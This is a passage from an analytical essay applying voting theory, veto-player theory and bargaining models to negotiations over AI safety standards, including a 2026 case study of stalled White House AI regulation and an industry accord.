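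In the example with five parties and one scale of stringency, the ideal points are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, so the median is 4. State A, Company D and State B vote for 4 over a draft at 5. State B, Company E and State C vote for 4 over a draft at 3. A draft at the mean, 4.6, also loses to 4, by three votes to two. The median beats every other draft for the same reason: a majority of the parties have ideal points at or below 4, and a majority have ideal points at or above it.

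Parties at the extremes have very little effect on the result. If State C moved from 8 to 10, the outcome would still be 4. But the result depends on the states accepting the majority's decision. State A prefers the fallback of 1 to a standard of 4, and outside a body with majority voting it could decline to sign.

Black's result also explains the cycle among testing, reporting and licensing. When three options lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last. In the cycle, each requirement is some state's last choice, so none of them can be the middle one. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, likewise notes that no arrangement of the options makes all three rankings in such a cycle single-peaked. If the states had cared only about the burden on companies, they might have agreed that reporting was the lightest requirement and licensing the heaviest,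 in which case no state would have ranked testing last. State B ranked it last because it lacked laboratories.

Actual negotiations over AI mix considerations in this way. No single scale can measure both American objections to foreign inspectors and Chinese requests for access to technology.

### Why the middle disappears in two dimensions

Suppose three other states, F, G and H, negotiate over how strictly developers must test models and how quickly they must report incidents. Each subject has a scale from 0 to 10. State F's ideal package is 2 for testing and 2 for reporting. State G wants 8 for testing and 2 for reporting, and State H wants 5 for testing and 8 for reporting. On a graph, the three ideal points form a triangle. Of any two packages, each state prefers the one whose straight-line distance from its ideal point is shorter.

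The natural compromise is the centre of the triangle, which sets testing at 5 and reporting at 4. The table compares it with three other packages.

| Package | Testing | Reporting | Distance from F | Distance from G | Distance from H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Midpoint between F and G | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| F–H compromise | 3 | 4 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Strict package | 9 | 7 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

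The midpoint beats the centre because it is closer to both States F and G. State H can then offer State F the compromise at 3 and 4, which both of them prefer to the midpoint. But States G and H prefer the centre to that compromise, so the three packages form a cycle.

States G and H also prefer the strict package to the F–H compromise, so the strict package passes if somebody proposes it at that stage. In each of the three votes, a majority honestly supported what it preferred, yet the states have moved from the centre to a package that all three like less than the centre.

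In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a package can survive every majority vote. Roughly, one party's ideal point must be at the package, and the others must form pairs that want to move it in exactly opposite directions. This is easy on a single line. At 4, for example, State A and Company D want to move down, while Company E and State C want to move up. With two subjects, the directions must still be exactly opposite, and a slight change in one party's ideal point can destroy the balance. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that, when parties judge packages by their distance from their ideal points and no such balance exists, a series of majority votes can lead from any package to any other.

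A dispute over costs is a simpler case of the same instability. If three states must pay for a shared testing laboratory and each wants to pay as little as possible, any two can outvote the third and make it pay more. The third can then win over one of the two with a better offer. Knowing that every party is selfish narrows the range of possible preferences but does not remove the instability.

Real legislatures don't usually keep changing their choice like this, and one explanation is their rules. If F, G and H had to settle testing and reporting separately, the median position would win on each, giving 5 for testing and 2 for reporting. That package is stable as long as nobody may propose changing both numbers at once. State H would be unhappy with it because it wanted 8 for reporting. A different rule, such as a vote on whole packages drafted by a committee, could have given State H a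 result closer to what it wanted.

### Larger majorities

Another remedy is to require more than a bare majority before a new package replaces the old one. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, observe that without limits on preferences, cycles remain possible under any requirement short of 100 per cent. They then show that a 64 per cent majority is enough to prevent cycles if voters' attitudes are similar enough. They restrict both each voter's preferences and how preferences are spread across the population. The second restriction roughly rules out sharply separate camps.

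The required majority rises with the number of subjects, from 50 per cent with one to about 56 per cent with two and about 58 per cent with three, but it never exceeds 63.2 per cent. In their later paper, Caplin and Nalebuff generalised the restrictions and showed that no package can then beat the mean voter's favourite under the 64 per cent rule. The mean voter thus plays the role that the median voter plays when there is only one subject.

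States F, G and H do not meet the restrictions, because each forms a separate camp. Two votes out of three is 67 per cent, so a 64 per cent rule would have allowed every change in the example. Caplin and Nalebuff's assumptions fit a large electorate better than a dozen governments, and they fit rival great powers worst. Existing bodies still set their thresholds near this level. ISO generally requires two-thirds of its participating members to support a standard and no more than a quarter of the votes to be against it. Before 2004, the qualified majority in the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, was about 71 per cent of the votes.

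### Misstated preferences

So far the parties have been honest, but they may gain by misstating what they want. Suppose the chair puts testing against reporting, and then the winner against licensing. If everybody votes honestly, testing wins the first vote and licensing wins the second, which is State A's worst result. State A can do better by voting for reporting in the first vote, even though it prefers testing. Reporting then wins both votes with the support of A and B, and State A gets its second choice.

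Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this weakness is general. If a rule selects one option from the parties' rankings without using chance, and more than two options can win, then either one party can always dictate the winner or some party will sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking. Gibbard's version also covers systems in which parties award grades or points. If such a system has more than two possible outcomes and no dictator, a party's best move can depend on what it expects the others to do.

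Like Arrow's theorem, the result assumes that parties may have any preferences. When the options lie on a single line and preferences are single-peaked, no party gains by lying if the median ideal point is chosen. Company E, whose ideal point is 6, gains nothing by claiming 10, because the median stays at 4. If it claimed 3, the median would fall to 3, further from its ideal point.

Taking the mean gives parties a reason to exaggerate. If Company E claims 10 while the others are honest, the mean rises from 4.6 to 5.4, which is closer to Company E's ideal. In response, State C will also claim 10, State A and Company D will claim 0, and State B will have to claim 0 as well to bring the mean to its ideal point of 4. No party can then gain by changing its claim. The result is reasonable, but every party has claimed an extreme position, so an observer who took the claims literally would conclude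 that the parties were too far apart to agree.

A government that opens AI negotiations by demanding licensing for every frontier model may want exactly that, or it may be asking for more than it wants because it expects a compromise.

### When the findings contradict the verdict

A joint standard may define a danger threshold, require a decision on whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, and state what happens if they are not. The body that applies the standard must then often make several connected judgments rather than just choose between options. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that majority voting can make the body's judgments contradict each other even when each member's views are consistent.

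Suppose a three-member board applies a standard that requires stopping a model's release if and only if the model crosses the danger threshold and its safeguards are insufficient.

| | Does the model cross the threshold? | Are the safeguards insufficient? | Must release stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

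Each member has applied the standard correctly, yet the board as a whole finds that both conditions hold and also that release may continue. Members 1 and 2 form the majority on the threshold, and Members 1 and 3 form the majority on safeguards, so only Member 1 belongs to both majorities.

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In List and Pettit's example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Most judges find that there was a valid contract, and most find that the defendant broke it, but most also find the defendant not liable. The defendant therefore wins if the court votes directly on liability, but loses if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them.

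With three premises, the contradiction can be starker. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the purchase.

List and Pettit prove that other procedures face the same difficulty. They require the group's judgments to be complete (for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation), to be consistent, and to include whatever follows logically from them. The procedure must also work for every combination of rational individual judgments (universal domain), give the same result if the members swap places (anonymity), and decide every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' judgments on that proposition (systematicity).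 No procedure meets all these conditions when the propositions include two separate claims and their conjunction. The theorem resembles Arrow's, but according to the companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, neither is a trivial corollary of the other.

Drafters can avoid this problem by relaxing one of these demands, and their choice affects who wins. They can give priority to the premises, which relaxes systematicity. For instance, they might write that the developer "shall" suspend release if the board finds the threshold crossed and the safeguards insufficient. The board then votes only on the two findings, and in the example release stops. If they write instead that the board "may order" a suspension, the members will probably vote on the suspension itself, and release continues. The developer can then defend the release by citing that vote,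 although its critics can cite the two findings against it.

Deciding the premises first can tempt members to misreport their beliefs. Member 2 believes the model crosses the threshold but sees no need to stop its release. By denying that the model crosses the threshold, Member 2 can create a majority against that finding and keep the model on the market. Attaching an automatic consequence to a technical finding may therefore distort the finding. Specialists who don't answer to the governments concerned could make the findings to guard against this, although these specialists may also care about the outcome.

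Another option is to relax anonymity and let a chair or a court resolve contradictions, perhaps subject to appeal. The board could instead relax completeness by accepting only what a large majority supports. For three connected propositions, List and Pettit's formula requires more than two-thirds, which means unanimity on a board of three. The board in the example would then accept none of the three propositions or their negations, so the standard would need a rule for whether a model goes on sale while the board is undecided.

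Sometimes the members' views are similar enough to prevent the problem. If the members differed only in general caution, so that those who answered yes to a question were always more cautious than those who answered no, the middle member would be in the majority on every question. The board's answers would then be as consistent as that member's. This is the counterpart of Black's result, and its condition is not met here for a similar reason. Member 2 is more worried about the threshold and Member 3 about the safeguards, so neither is more cautious overall.

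The contradiction can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. An AI body could set a threshold one year, approve a test of safeguards the next, and only later have to deal with a model that fails both. If the institution envisaged in the September Call attached consequences to its thresholds, it would need rules on whether states were meeting to confirm the facts or to vote again on what to do.

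### Bargaining without votes

A sceptic could object that all of this concerns voting, while states usually negotiate a text and then decide individually whether to sign. The Paris Call, for example, was not put to a majority vote.

The objection is partly right. When every party must consent, two states cannot impose a package on a third, so majorities cannot keep replacing a text that everyone has accepted. Negotiators can also offer money, technology or concessions on other subjects, none of which appears in a simple vote. But some joint standards do go to a vote, including ISO standards and much EU legislation.

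Arrow's framework applies to more than ballots, and bargaining shares several of voting's problems. Parties can exaggerate in both, and cycles can also arise in bargaining when states are free to choose their partners. Suppose any two of States A, B and C can launch a joint requirement, and States A and C agree on testing. State B can then offer State C licensing, which both prefer to testing. State A can then offer State B reporting, which both prefer to licensing. State C can then win State A back by offering testing, which both prefer to reporting. The states' preferences alone would not stop this cycle, though binding agreements or the difficulty of switching partners might.

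Whoever controls the agenda can also influence the result of bargaining. In a model by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, one party drafts a proposal and the others can only accept or reject it. Slapin's *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* gives the solution for two parties. If the drafter wants much more change than the other party, it offers a proposal that the other party likes exactly as much as the fallback, which is the outcome if the proposal is rejected. Otherwise, the drafter proposes the outcome it most prefers.

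The same logic applies to the five-party example if a draft needs three acceptances to replace the fallback of 1. State B, in the middle, prefers anything between 1 and 7 to the fallback, so State C can propose slightly less than 7 and get the support of State B and Company E. If State A writes the draft, it can propose 2, which all five prefer to 1. With the same preferences and decision rule, the result ranges from 2 to almost 7 depending on who writes the draft.

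This power shrinks if the others can amend the draft or leave and write their own. Hosts and drafters may still influence a text that nobody votes on, as France did when it hosted the talks on the Paris Call and the Ditchley Foundation did when it drafted the Dumfries House Principles.

The best evidence on whether outcomes follow procedure or bargaining comes from the EU. *The European Union Decides*, a book by a team that included Robert Thomson and Christopher Achen, compared several models' predictions with the actual outcomes on 162 controversial issues. The issues came from 66 legislative proposals that predated the EU's 2004 enlargement. Informants, many of whom had taken part in the negotiations, placed each government's position and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. They also estimated how much each party cared about the issue (its salience).

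The most accurate was the compromise model, which predicts a weighted average of the parties' positions:

predicted outcome = sum of (position × power × salience) ÷ sum of (power × salience)

If the five parties in the example have equal power and care equally, the model predicts the mean, 4.6. If State C cares twice as much as the others, the prediction rises to about 5.2. The model doesn't account for who drafts the text or the order in which parties vote, except as these affect a party's power.

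The compromise model was the best of the models, but it still forecast real decisions inaccurately. According to Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, Achen (2009) found in *Evaluating political decision-making models* that its predictions typically missed by 17 to 27 points out of 100, depending on the procedure and voting rule. The plain mean of the parties' positions, which relies on no theory, did just as well. On the scale from 0 to 10, an error of that size would be 1.7 to 2.7 points, so a forecast of 4.6 would be compatible with anything from about 2 to about 7.

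The model's measure of power may be part of the problem. The standard version measures power by how often a state's votes could turn a losing coalition into a winning one. By that measure, large states have two or three times the power of small ones under qualified majority voting. But Golub reports that states with more votes got no closer to the outcomes they wanted, and sometimes got further away. In pairwise comparisons, Finland did better than France, Germany and Italy.

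However, a state that gets what it wants is not necessarily powerful. It may just happen to agree with influential neighbours. *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, by Schneider, Finke and Bailer, uses this distinction between power and luck to compare models on the 66 decisions. The best-performing model took salience into account.

Slapin raised a more basic doubt about whether the tests could detect agenda control when positions were measured inaccurately. He simulated 150 issues on which agenda control determined every outcome, then added random errors to the measured positions. With errors of about 2 points, a statistical test always identified agenda control as the better explanation. With errors of about 4 points it did so in 77 per cent of simulations, and with errors of about 8 points in fewer than 2 per cent. Errors tend to cancel out in the bargaining model because it resembles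 an average, but the agenda model depends heavily on a few exact positions. Informants' estimates could easily be off by 8 points, so the tests might favour bargaining even if procedure determined the outcomes.

Leinaweaver and Thomson replied in *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* that Slapin's result came from an unrealistic assumption about how preferences are distributed. In his simulation, one party nearly always wanted more integration than the other. Using simulated preferences closer to those researchers have observed, they still defended the compromise model's advantage. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* reports that a different model, based on competitive and potentially coercive politics, outperformed competing models in most tests on EU data.

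The compromise model's record partly supports the sceptic. Even in a body with formal voting rules, outcomes look more like bargains in which strongly held views count for more. But Company E exploited a weakness of weighted averages. Golub points out that the model doesn't penalise extreme positions, so parties that expected a weighted average would have reason to exaggerate.

The tests also leave open whether cycles matter, because researchers placed each issue on its own line from 0 to 100, and no cycle can occur on a single line with single-peaked preferences. In a review of earlier work, Junge and Koenig (2007) noted that predictions depended on whether researchers used one dimension or two, but hardly at all on how they interpreted the procedure. Thomson's later study, *Resolving Controversy in the European Union*, covers more than 300 issues, which makes comparisons between models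 more reliable. But if each issue is measured separately, the data cannot show how parties trade one against another. When an AI standard combines testing, reporting and licensing, what the parties sign may depend on those trades.

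## Why the need for everyone's consent produces deadlock or weak standards

A state can refuse to sign a treaty, and a company can refuse to sign a pledge. When an agreement needs every signature, the party that wants the least change usually determines how strict it can be. The others can accept a weak standard, offer that party something in return for agreeing to a stricter one, or hold out and hope it gives way. Holding out can leave everyone without a standard for years.

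### The most reluctant party sets the limit

In the five-party example, a party accepts a draft only if it is closer to the party's ideal point than the fallback of 1 is. State A, with an ideal point of 2, accepts nothing above 3. Company D, with an ideal point of 3, accepts drafts up to 5, and State B accepts drafts up to 7. Company E and State C accept any draft on the scale that is stricter than the fallback.

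The win-set is the set of agreements that every party whose consent is needed prefers to the fallback. If all five must consent, the win-set contains only standards between 1 and 3. The median ideal point, 4, would win a majority vote. Four of the five parties prefer it to the fallback, but State A does not.

For any party whose ideal point is above the fallback, the limit is:

highest acceptable standard = (2 × ideal point) − fallback

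If the fallback fell to 0, meaning no testing, State A would accept drafts up to 4. It would reject every change if the fallback rose to 2, because it would already have what it wanted.

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory on this reasoning in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a party whose consent is needed to replace the fallback. Adding a veto player can shrink the win-set, depending on what the newcomer wants, but can never enlarge it. In the example, a sixth party with an ideal point of 5 would change nothing, because it would accept everything that State A accepts. A sixth party with an ideal point of 1.5 would lower the limit from 3 to 2. Twenty like-minded governments may therefore agree more easily than two whose ideal points are far apart.

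The theory also explains why weak standards last. Suppose the five parties adopt a standard just below 3, and it becomes the fallback for later talks. State A now wants a laxer standard, while State B, Company E and State C want a stricter one, so at least one party would oppose any change. For the same reason, the parties could not unanimously agree to replace any fallback between 2 and 8. Even if new evidence of danger raised every ideal point except State A's, the standard would not change.

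Tsebelis's theory is harder to apply to real governments, because it is not always clear who has a veto. The British monarch has a formal veto over legislation but never uses it, while an interest group with no formal role may be able to stop a bill. Political scientists also dispute some of the theory's predictions. The theory implies that democracies that share power widely should be slow to change their policies, but Anthony McGann and Michael Latner argued in *The Calculus of Consensus Democracy* (2013) that the evidence does not support this.

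The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described the same limit in international negotiations in a 1980 book on fisheries management. According to his "law of the least ambitious program", joint action will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts. The law applies only when every significant party must agree and the parties judge the measure solely on its own merits. Negotiators can therefore escape it by leaving the reluctant party out or by giving that party a reason to sign that is unrelated to the measure.

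### Paying for consent and trading across subjects

Side payments are the simplest such reason. Suppose each step on the scale is worth $10 million to every party. A standard of 4 would leave State A $10 million worse off than the fallback. But State B, Company E and State C would each gain $10 million if the standard rose from 3 to 4. They could pay State A slightly more than $10 million and still have almost $20 million left. Company D prefers 3, but it would sign without payment because 4 is still better for it than the fallback.

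Paying for a 5 would not make sense, because Company E and State C would gain another $10 million each while the other three would lose $10 million each. The parties' total gain is largest at 4, so in this example side payments bring the outcome back to the median.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol used side payments in 1990, when they agreed on a fund to help developing countries meet the cost of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. States that want strict tests of AI models could similarly pay for laboratories in countries that have none. State B, which ranked testing last in the earlier voting example, had no such laboratories.

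Payments reward reluctance. Once Company D sees State A receive $10 million, it has reason to claim that it can't accept a 4 either. Payments also do little to persuade a government that objects to foreign inspection on principle.

Negotiators can instead link two subjects in a package deal. Suppose State A wants its researchers to have access to frontier models, and State C controls that access. The table shows how much each would gain or lose compared with no agreement.

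| Proposal | State A | State C |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standard of 4 | −1 | +3 |
| Access to models for researchers | +2 | −1 |
| Both together | +1 | +2 |

Each proposal fails on its own because one of the two states would lose from it. Both states gain from the package, and so do the other three parties if access does not affect them. Such a deal may be possible in practice, since China has asked for common rules and access to technology in the same speeches, and India cares mainly about access.

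Linking issues works only when the parties value the issues differently. It can also slow a negotiation, because the whole agreement has to wait for its most difficult part. In the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, the United States and the European Community disagreed over agricultural subsidies for years, which held up the rest of the package. A deal that exchanged safety tests for access to advanced chips would bring in trade and defence ministries, and each might be able to block it.

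### When a government needs approval at home

A government that agrees to a standard abroad may still need a legislature, a ministry or an industry to accept it at home. Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), called this a two-level game. At one level governments bargain with each other, and at the other each government bargains with the domestic groups whose approval it needs. Those groups may approve an agreement by a formal vote or simply by not campaigning against it. A deal is possible only if some agreement is acceptable to the domestic groups in every country involved. Before the Falklands War, for example, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that failed at home.

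Domestic politics can also help governments agree. Putnam developed this idea after studying the 1978 Bonn summit, where governments promised economic policies that they would probably not have adopted alone. In each country, some influential people already wanted the policy, and the international deal gave them the support they had lacked. An American official who favours independent testing could use a foreign government's offer in the same way.

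Putnam's best-known claim is that a negotiator who is constrained at home may get a better deal. Suppose States B and C negotiate without the other three parties. State B's government has an ideal point of 4 and would accept up to 7, while State C's ideal point is 8. Both governments prefer 4 to anything lower, so they bargain over the range from 4 to 7. If they settle on the midpoint, they agree on 5.5.

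Now suppose that State B's parliament must ratify the agreement, and that the parliament wants less testing than the government does.

| Parliament's ideal point | Highest standard it ratifies | Likely agreement | Distance from State B's government's ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratification needed | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | None | None (fallback of 1) | 3 |

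A mildly reluctant parliament helps State B's government, because State C has to settle for less. A more reluctant one prevents State B's government from getting even the 4 it wants, and a hostile one prevents any agreement. Needing parliament's approval therefore helps the government only while some standard is acceptable to both the parliament and State C. It also helps only if State C believes that the parliament would vote no, and State C may have a demanding parliament of its own.

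World trade talks provide some evidence for the claim. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) describes how the Kennedy Round ended in 1967. Congress had given the American government authority to negotiate only until a fixed date. Other countries had expected the Americans to concede more rather than let the talks fail. They lost that hope when the administration did not ask Congress for more time, and the parties made the key concessions just before the deadline. In the Uruguay Round, by contrast, the American deadlines were easier to extend, and three of them passed without an agreement.

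However, Peter Evans's review of the case studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993) found that leaders rarely tried to limit their own room to negotiate deliberately, and that such attempts seldom worked. The Kennedy Round deadline was convincing partly because Congress, not the negotiators, had set it.

### The White House order that stalled

American policy in the summer of 2026 shows how domestic opposition can limit what a government is able to offer. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the administration had circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. The proposal was mild by the standards of other industries. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, pointed out that industry would have run the regulator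 under either model the administration was considering. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, wrote that the order had reportedly stalled by 28 August.

The Information later reported that the proposed body stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, says that Elon Musk also objected and that all three men raised their concerns with President Trump in separate conversations. They worried about who would be chosen to serve on the body and thought it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Huang also said publicly that no new laws or regulations were needed, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump*.

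*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) also drew on The Information but emphasised instead that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. The two explanations are compatible, since the executives' objections may have reduced officials' support for the draft.

In Putnam's terms, the officials who drafted the order were negotiating with the companies and then needed the president's approval for the result, but the objectors could go straight to him. According to Hindustan Times, some officials complained to AI executives that consensus was hard to build when the industry was divided and its chief executives contacted Trump directly.

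None of the three executives was a veto player in Tsebelis's sense. Trump could have signed the order over their objections, so the order legally needed only his consent. He also already favoured light regulation and might have rejected the draft without hearing from them. The episode is evidence that a few companies can influence the person who holds the veto, but we cannot tell from it how much their influence mattered.

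An earlier order raises the same difficulty. In May the White House invited executives to a signing ceremony, then postponed it on the day. The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before their release. Companies had pressed for 14 days. The investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him on the morning of the postponement. Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that Musk and Zuckerberg also helped persuade the White House to postpone, while OpenAI supported the order. But Musk said he had spoken to the president only after the decision, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg.

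Parts of the government disagreed too. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, cites reports that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were competing for control of model evaluation. Urged by his chief of staff and Treasury secretary, Trump eventually signed a slimmer version, the June order with the 30-day review.

The drop from 90 days to 30 looks like an example of the least ambitious program, but the length of the review was not the only issue. Sacks was reportedly concerned that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory, even though the draft order expressly ruled out reading it as a licensing requirement. A shorter review would not by itself have removed that concern.

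After the regulator stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved, according to 李. Because the companies had to agree before the government would act, reluctant companies gained another chance to delay government action. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three could proceed without Meta and Nvidia, but according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they would also lack government oversight.

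Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September, along with the three laboratories and Musk's xAI. Zuckerberg had helped originate the accord. He began thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before, according to Gold (2026), *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to what Zuckerberg had argued in public. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, its commitments did not appear to go much further than what frontier developers had already promised.

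The accord fits Underdal's law quite well. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted a body with federal oversight, so half of the eventual signatories supported a stricter arrangement. All six signed a text that the most reluctant of them could accept. But the president's own dislike of regulation could have produced the same text even if all six companies had wanted a stricter one. The accord also says that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This may matter more than its other commitments if it makes them less afraid of breaking competition law by cooperating, though they would still need to agree at those meetings.

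The events of the summer helped other governments judge what American negotiators can deliver. If a president will not approve an industry-run regulator at home, his officials can hardly promise an international one, and a foreign government that insists on one will probably get nothing.

### Waiting for the other side to give way

Negotiations can be slow even when the win-set contains many agreements. In the battle of the sexes described earlier, States B and C both preferred either of two drafts to the fallback, but each hoped the other would concede. In Fearon's model of this delay, two states bargain over two deals, and neither takes effect until one state gives up the deal it prefers. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

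Suppose each of two states values a year under its own draft at 3, a year under its rival's draft at 1, and a year without a standard at 0. Both discount the future at the same rate, r. If r is 0.1, a benefit a year away is worth about 10 per cent less than the same benefit now.

A state that concedes now starts to receive 1 a year. If it waits instead, it gives up that income for the time being, but the rival may concede in the meantime. In that event the state receives 3 a year instead of 1, and a permanent gain of 2 a year is worth 2/r today. Waiting and conceding are equally attractive when the rival's rate of concession, multiplied by 2/r, equals 1:

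rival's rate of concession = r/2

In a contest that lasts, each side concedes at a rate of r/2, where r is the annual discount rate. If the rival were likelier than this to concede, the state would never give way, and if the rival were less likely to, the state would give way at once. Neither case would produce a contest. Together the two sides end the contest at a rate of r, so the expected delay is 1/r, which is 10 years at a discount rate of 0.1 and 2 years at 0.5.

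More patient states take longer to agree because they value a lasting advantage more and mind a year's delay less. But patience also makes an agreement easier to enforce, since a state that cares about the future has more to lose if cooperation breaks down.

The delay also depends on how much the drafts differ. The table repeats the calculation with the rival's draft worth 2 a year instead of 1.

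| Discount rate | Expected delay if the rival's draft is worth 1 | Expected delay if the rival's draft is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 6 months |

A mediator could thus save several years by persuading each side to make its draft less one-sided, even without finding a compromise that both liked equally. In a milder example from Fearon himself, winning is only 20 per cent better than losing, and at a discount rate of 0.1 the states agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time.

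If neither state concedes at once, each is indifferent between waiting and conceding, because the expected losses from delay equal the expected gain from getting its own draft adopted. On average, each state therefore does no better than if it had accepted its rival's draft on the first day.

The model's most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are possible. States B and C could meet halfway between 4 and 6, and in many models where the parties know each other's preferences and can offer any compromise, they agree immediately. Fearon concedes this but gives two reasons why delay may persist. A government that has built a domestic coalition behind one draft may find it hard to build another behind a different draft. Each side also may not know how badly the other needs a deal, so a state that can live comfortably without one shows this by waiting, and it tends to get its way.

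In a negotiation over AI safety, the party that least minds what happens if talks fail can probably wait longest. It limits which drafts the others can adopt, and it can hold out for the one it likes best among those that remain.

Fearon's evidence comes mainly from case studies. The last three rounds of world trade talks before he wrote stalled over who would make the final concessions, while monitoring and enforcement caused much less trouble. Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little sign that fear of broken promises had hampered the Bonn summit. Fearon warns that this does not mean enforcement is unimportant. If states expect a deal to be unenforceable, they have no reason to bargain hard over its terms, and may not negotiate at all. Researchers who study serious negotiations therefore mostly see cases where the parties thought they could solve the enforcement problem.

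The White House accord took about a week from Zuckerberg's first idea to the signing ceremony, while the proposed regulator had stalled after weeks of drafting. Parties don't have much reason to hold out against a voluntary text that commits them to little. Long and bitter negotiations over a standard may mean that the parties expect it to constrain them.

### What a fast-moving technology changes

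An AI testing standard may be out of date in two or three years, so the benefit of winning the argument over it is temporary. Fearon shows that states agree sooner, on average, when the gains from cooperation will disappear at a known date. They have less to win by holding out, and each month of delay uses up some of the gains.

For the same payoffs of 3, 1 and 0, the expected delay is half the time until the standard becomes useless, if that time is fixed and the states do not discount future payoffs. A standard that would be useful for ten years arrives after five on average, and one that would be useful for two years arrives after one. Agreement comes sooner when the technology changes faster, but the standard still loses half of its useful life on average.

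The calculation assumes that the next standard starts from scratch. If the current text instead stays in force unless states agree to replace it, as in the earlier example of the weak standard, the winner keeps its advantage much longer. States then have reason to fight over a first AI standard as if it were permanent, even when they expect its technical details to be obsolete soon. They might bargain less hard if the text expired on a fixed date and no draft had priority in the next round.

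Rapid progress can also make waiting more harmful. If serious accidents reduce the value of a year without a standard from 0 to −1, the expected delay at a discount rate of 0.1 falls from ten years to five. The White House became more interested in oversight after two such alarms. Hindustan Times reports that officials began round-the-clock calls when they realised what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in a cyberattack, and that the Hugging Face break-in added to their fears in July. The regulator still stalled in August.

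Rapid progress can also prolong bargaining. A state that expects its companies to catch up may prefer to negotiate later, from a stronger position, and so may a leader that expects to extend its lead. Fearon's model does not include such shifts in power. If two rivals each expect to gain on the other, both will wait, although at least one of them must be wrong. The overall effect of fast progress is therefore hard to judge. It probably shortens bargaining when its main consequence is visible harm, but probably not when each side mainly expects its relative position to improve.

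### Delay in standards committees

Technical committees allow a more systematic test because they produce many documents under similar rules. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe, 2012) models their negotiations as wars of attrition. Companies often arrive with rival technologies, do not pay each other, and cannot easily combine their proposals, so the committee waits until one side gives up.

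Farrell and Simcoe see some benefit in the delay. If a company with a better proposal has more to gain from its adoption, it will hold out longer, so the committee will tend to choose the better technology. But in some circumstances the harm from delay outweighs this benefit, and an immediate random choice would be better for society. A neutral party that can break a deadlock may do better than either waiting or chance. Reducing the companies' private stake in the outcome shortens the contest and can even encourage them to improve their proposals.

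The argument for waiting is less convincing for safety tests than for device compatibility standards. A developer might hold out for a testing method because it detects more dangers, or because the developer's own models already pass it. In the second case, holding out leads to the method most convenient for the more stubborn company.

Simcoe tested the theory in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) with data from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the technical standards behind the internet. The task force took longer to produce standards as the internet became a commercial business between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe compared the standards with other documents the task force publishes, which do not carry the same endorsement and so give companies less to fight over. He measured commercial involvement partly from the email addresses of people in the discussions, and linked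 the slowdown in standards to conflicts over who would benefit.

The comparison is useful because a general increase in workload should have delayed both types of document. However, standards may also have become technically harder in ways that other documents did not. The comparison also concerns compatibility standards, where every company gains from having some common answer. A safety standard may have opponents who would prefer no standard and therefore benefit from delay.

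The formal rules of the main international bodies do not require unanimity. ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and say that it "need not imply unanimity". Excluding abstentions, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. When only participating members vote, the limit on opposing votes means that a draft effectively needs three-quarters in favour.

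In the five-party example, a three-quarters rule would require four votes. The next table shows how much the limit moves as fewer parties have to consent, with the fallback at 1.

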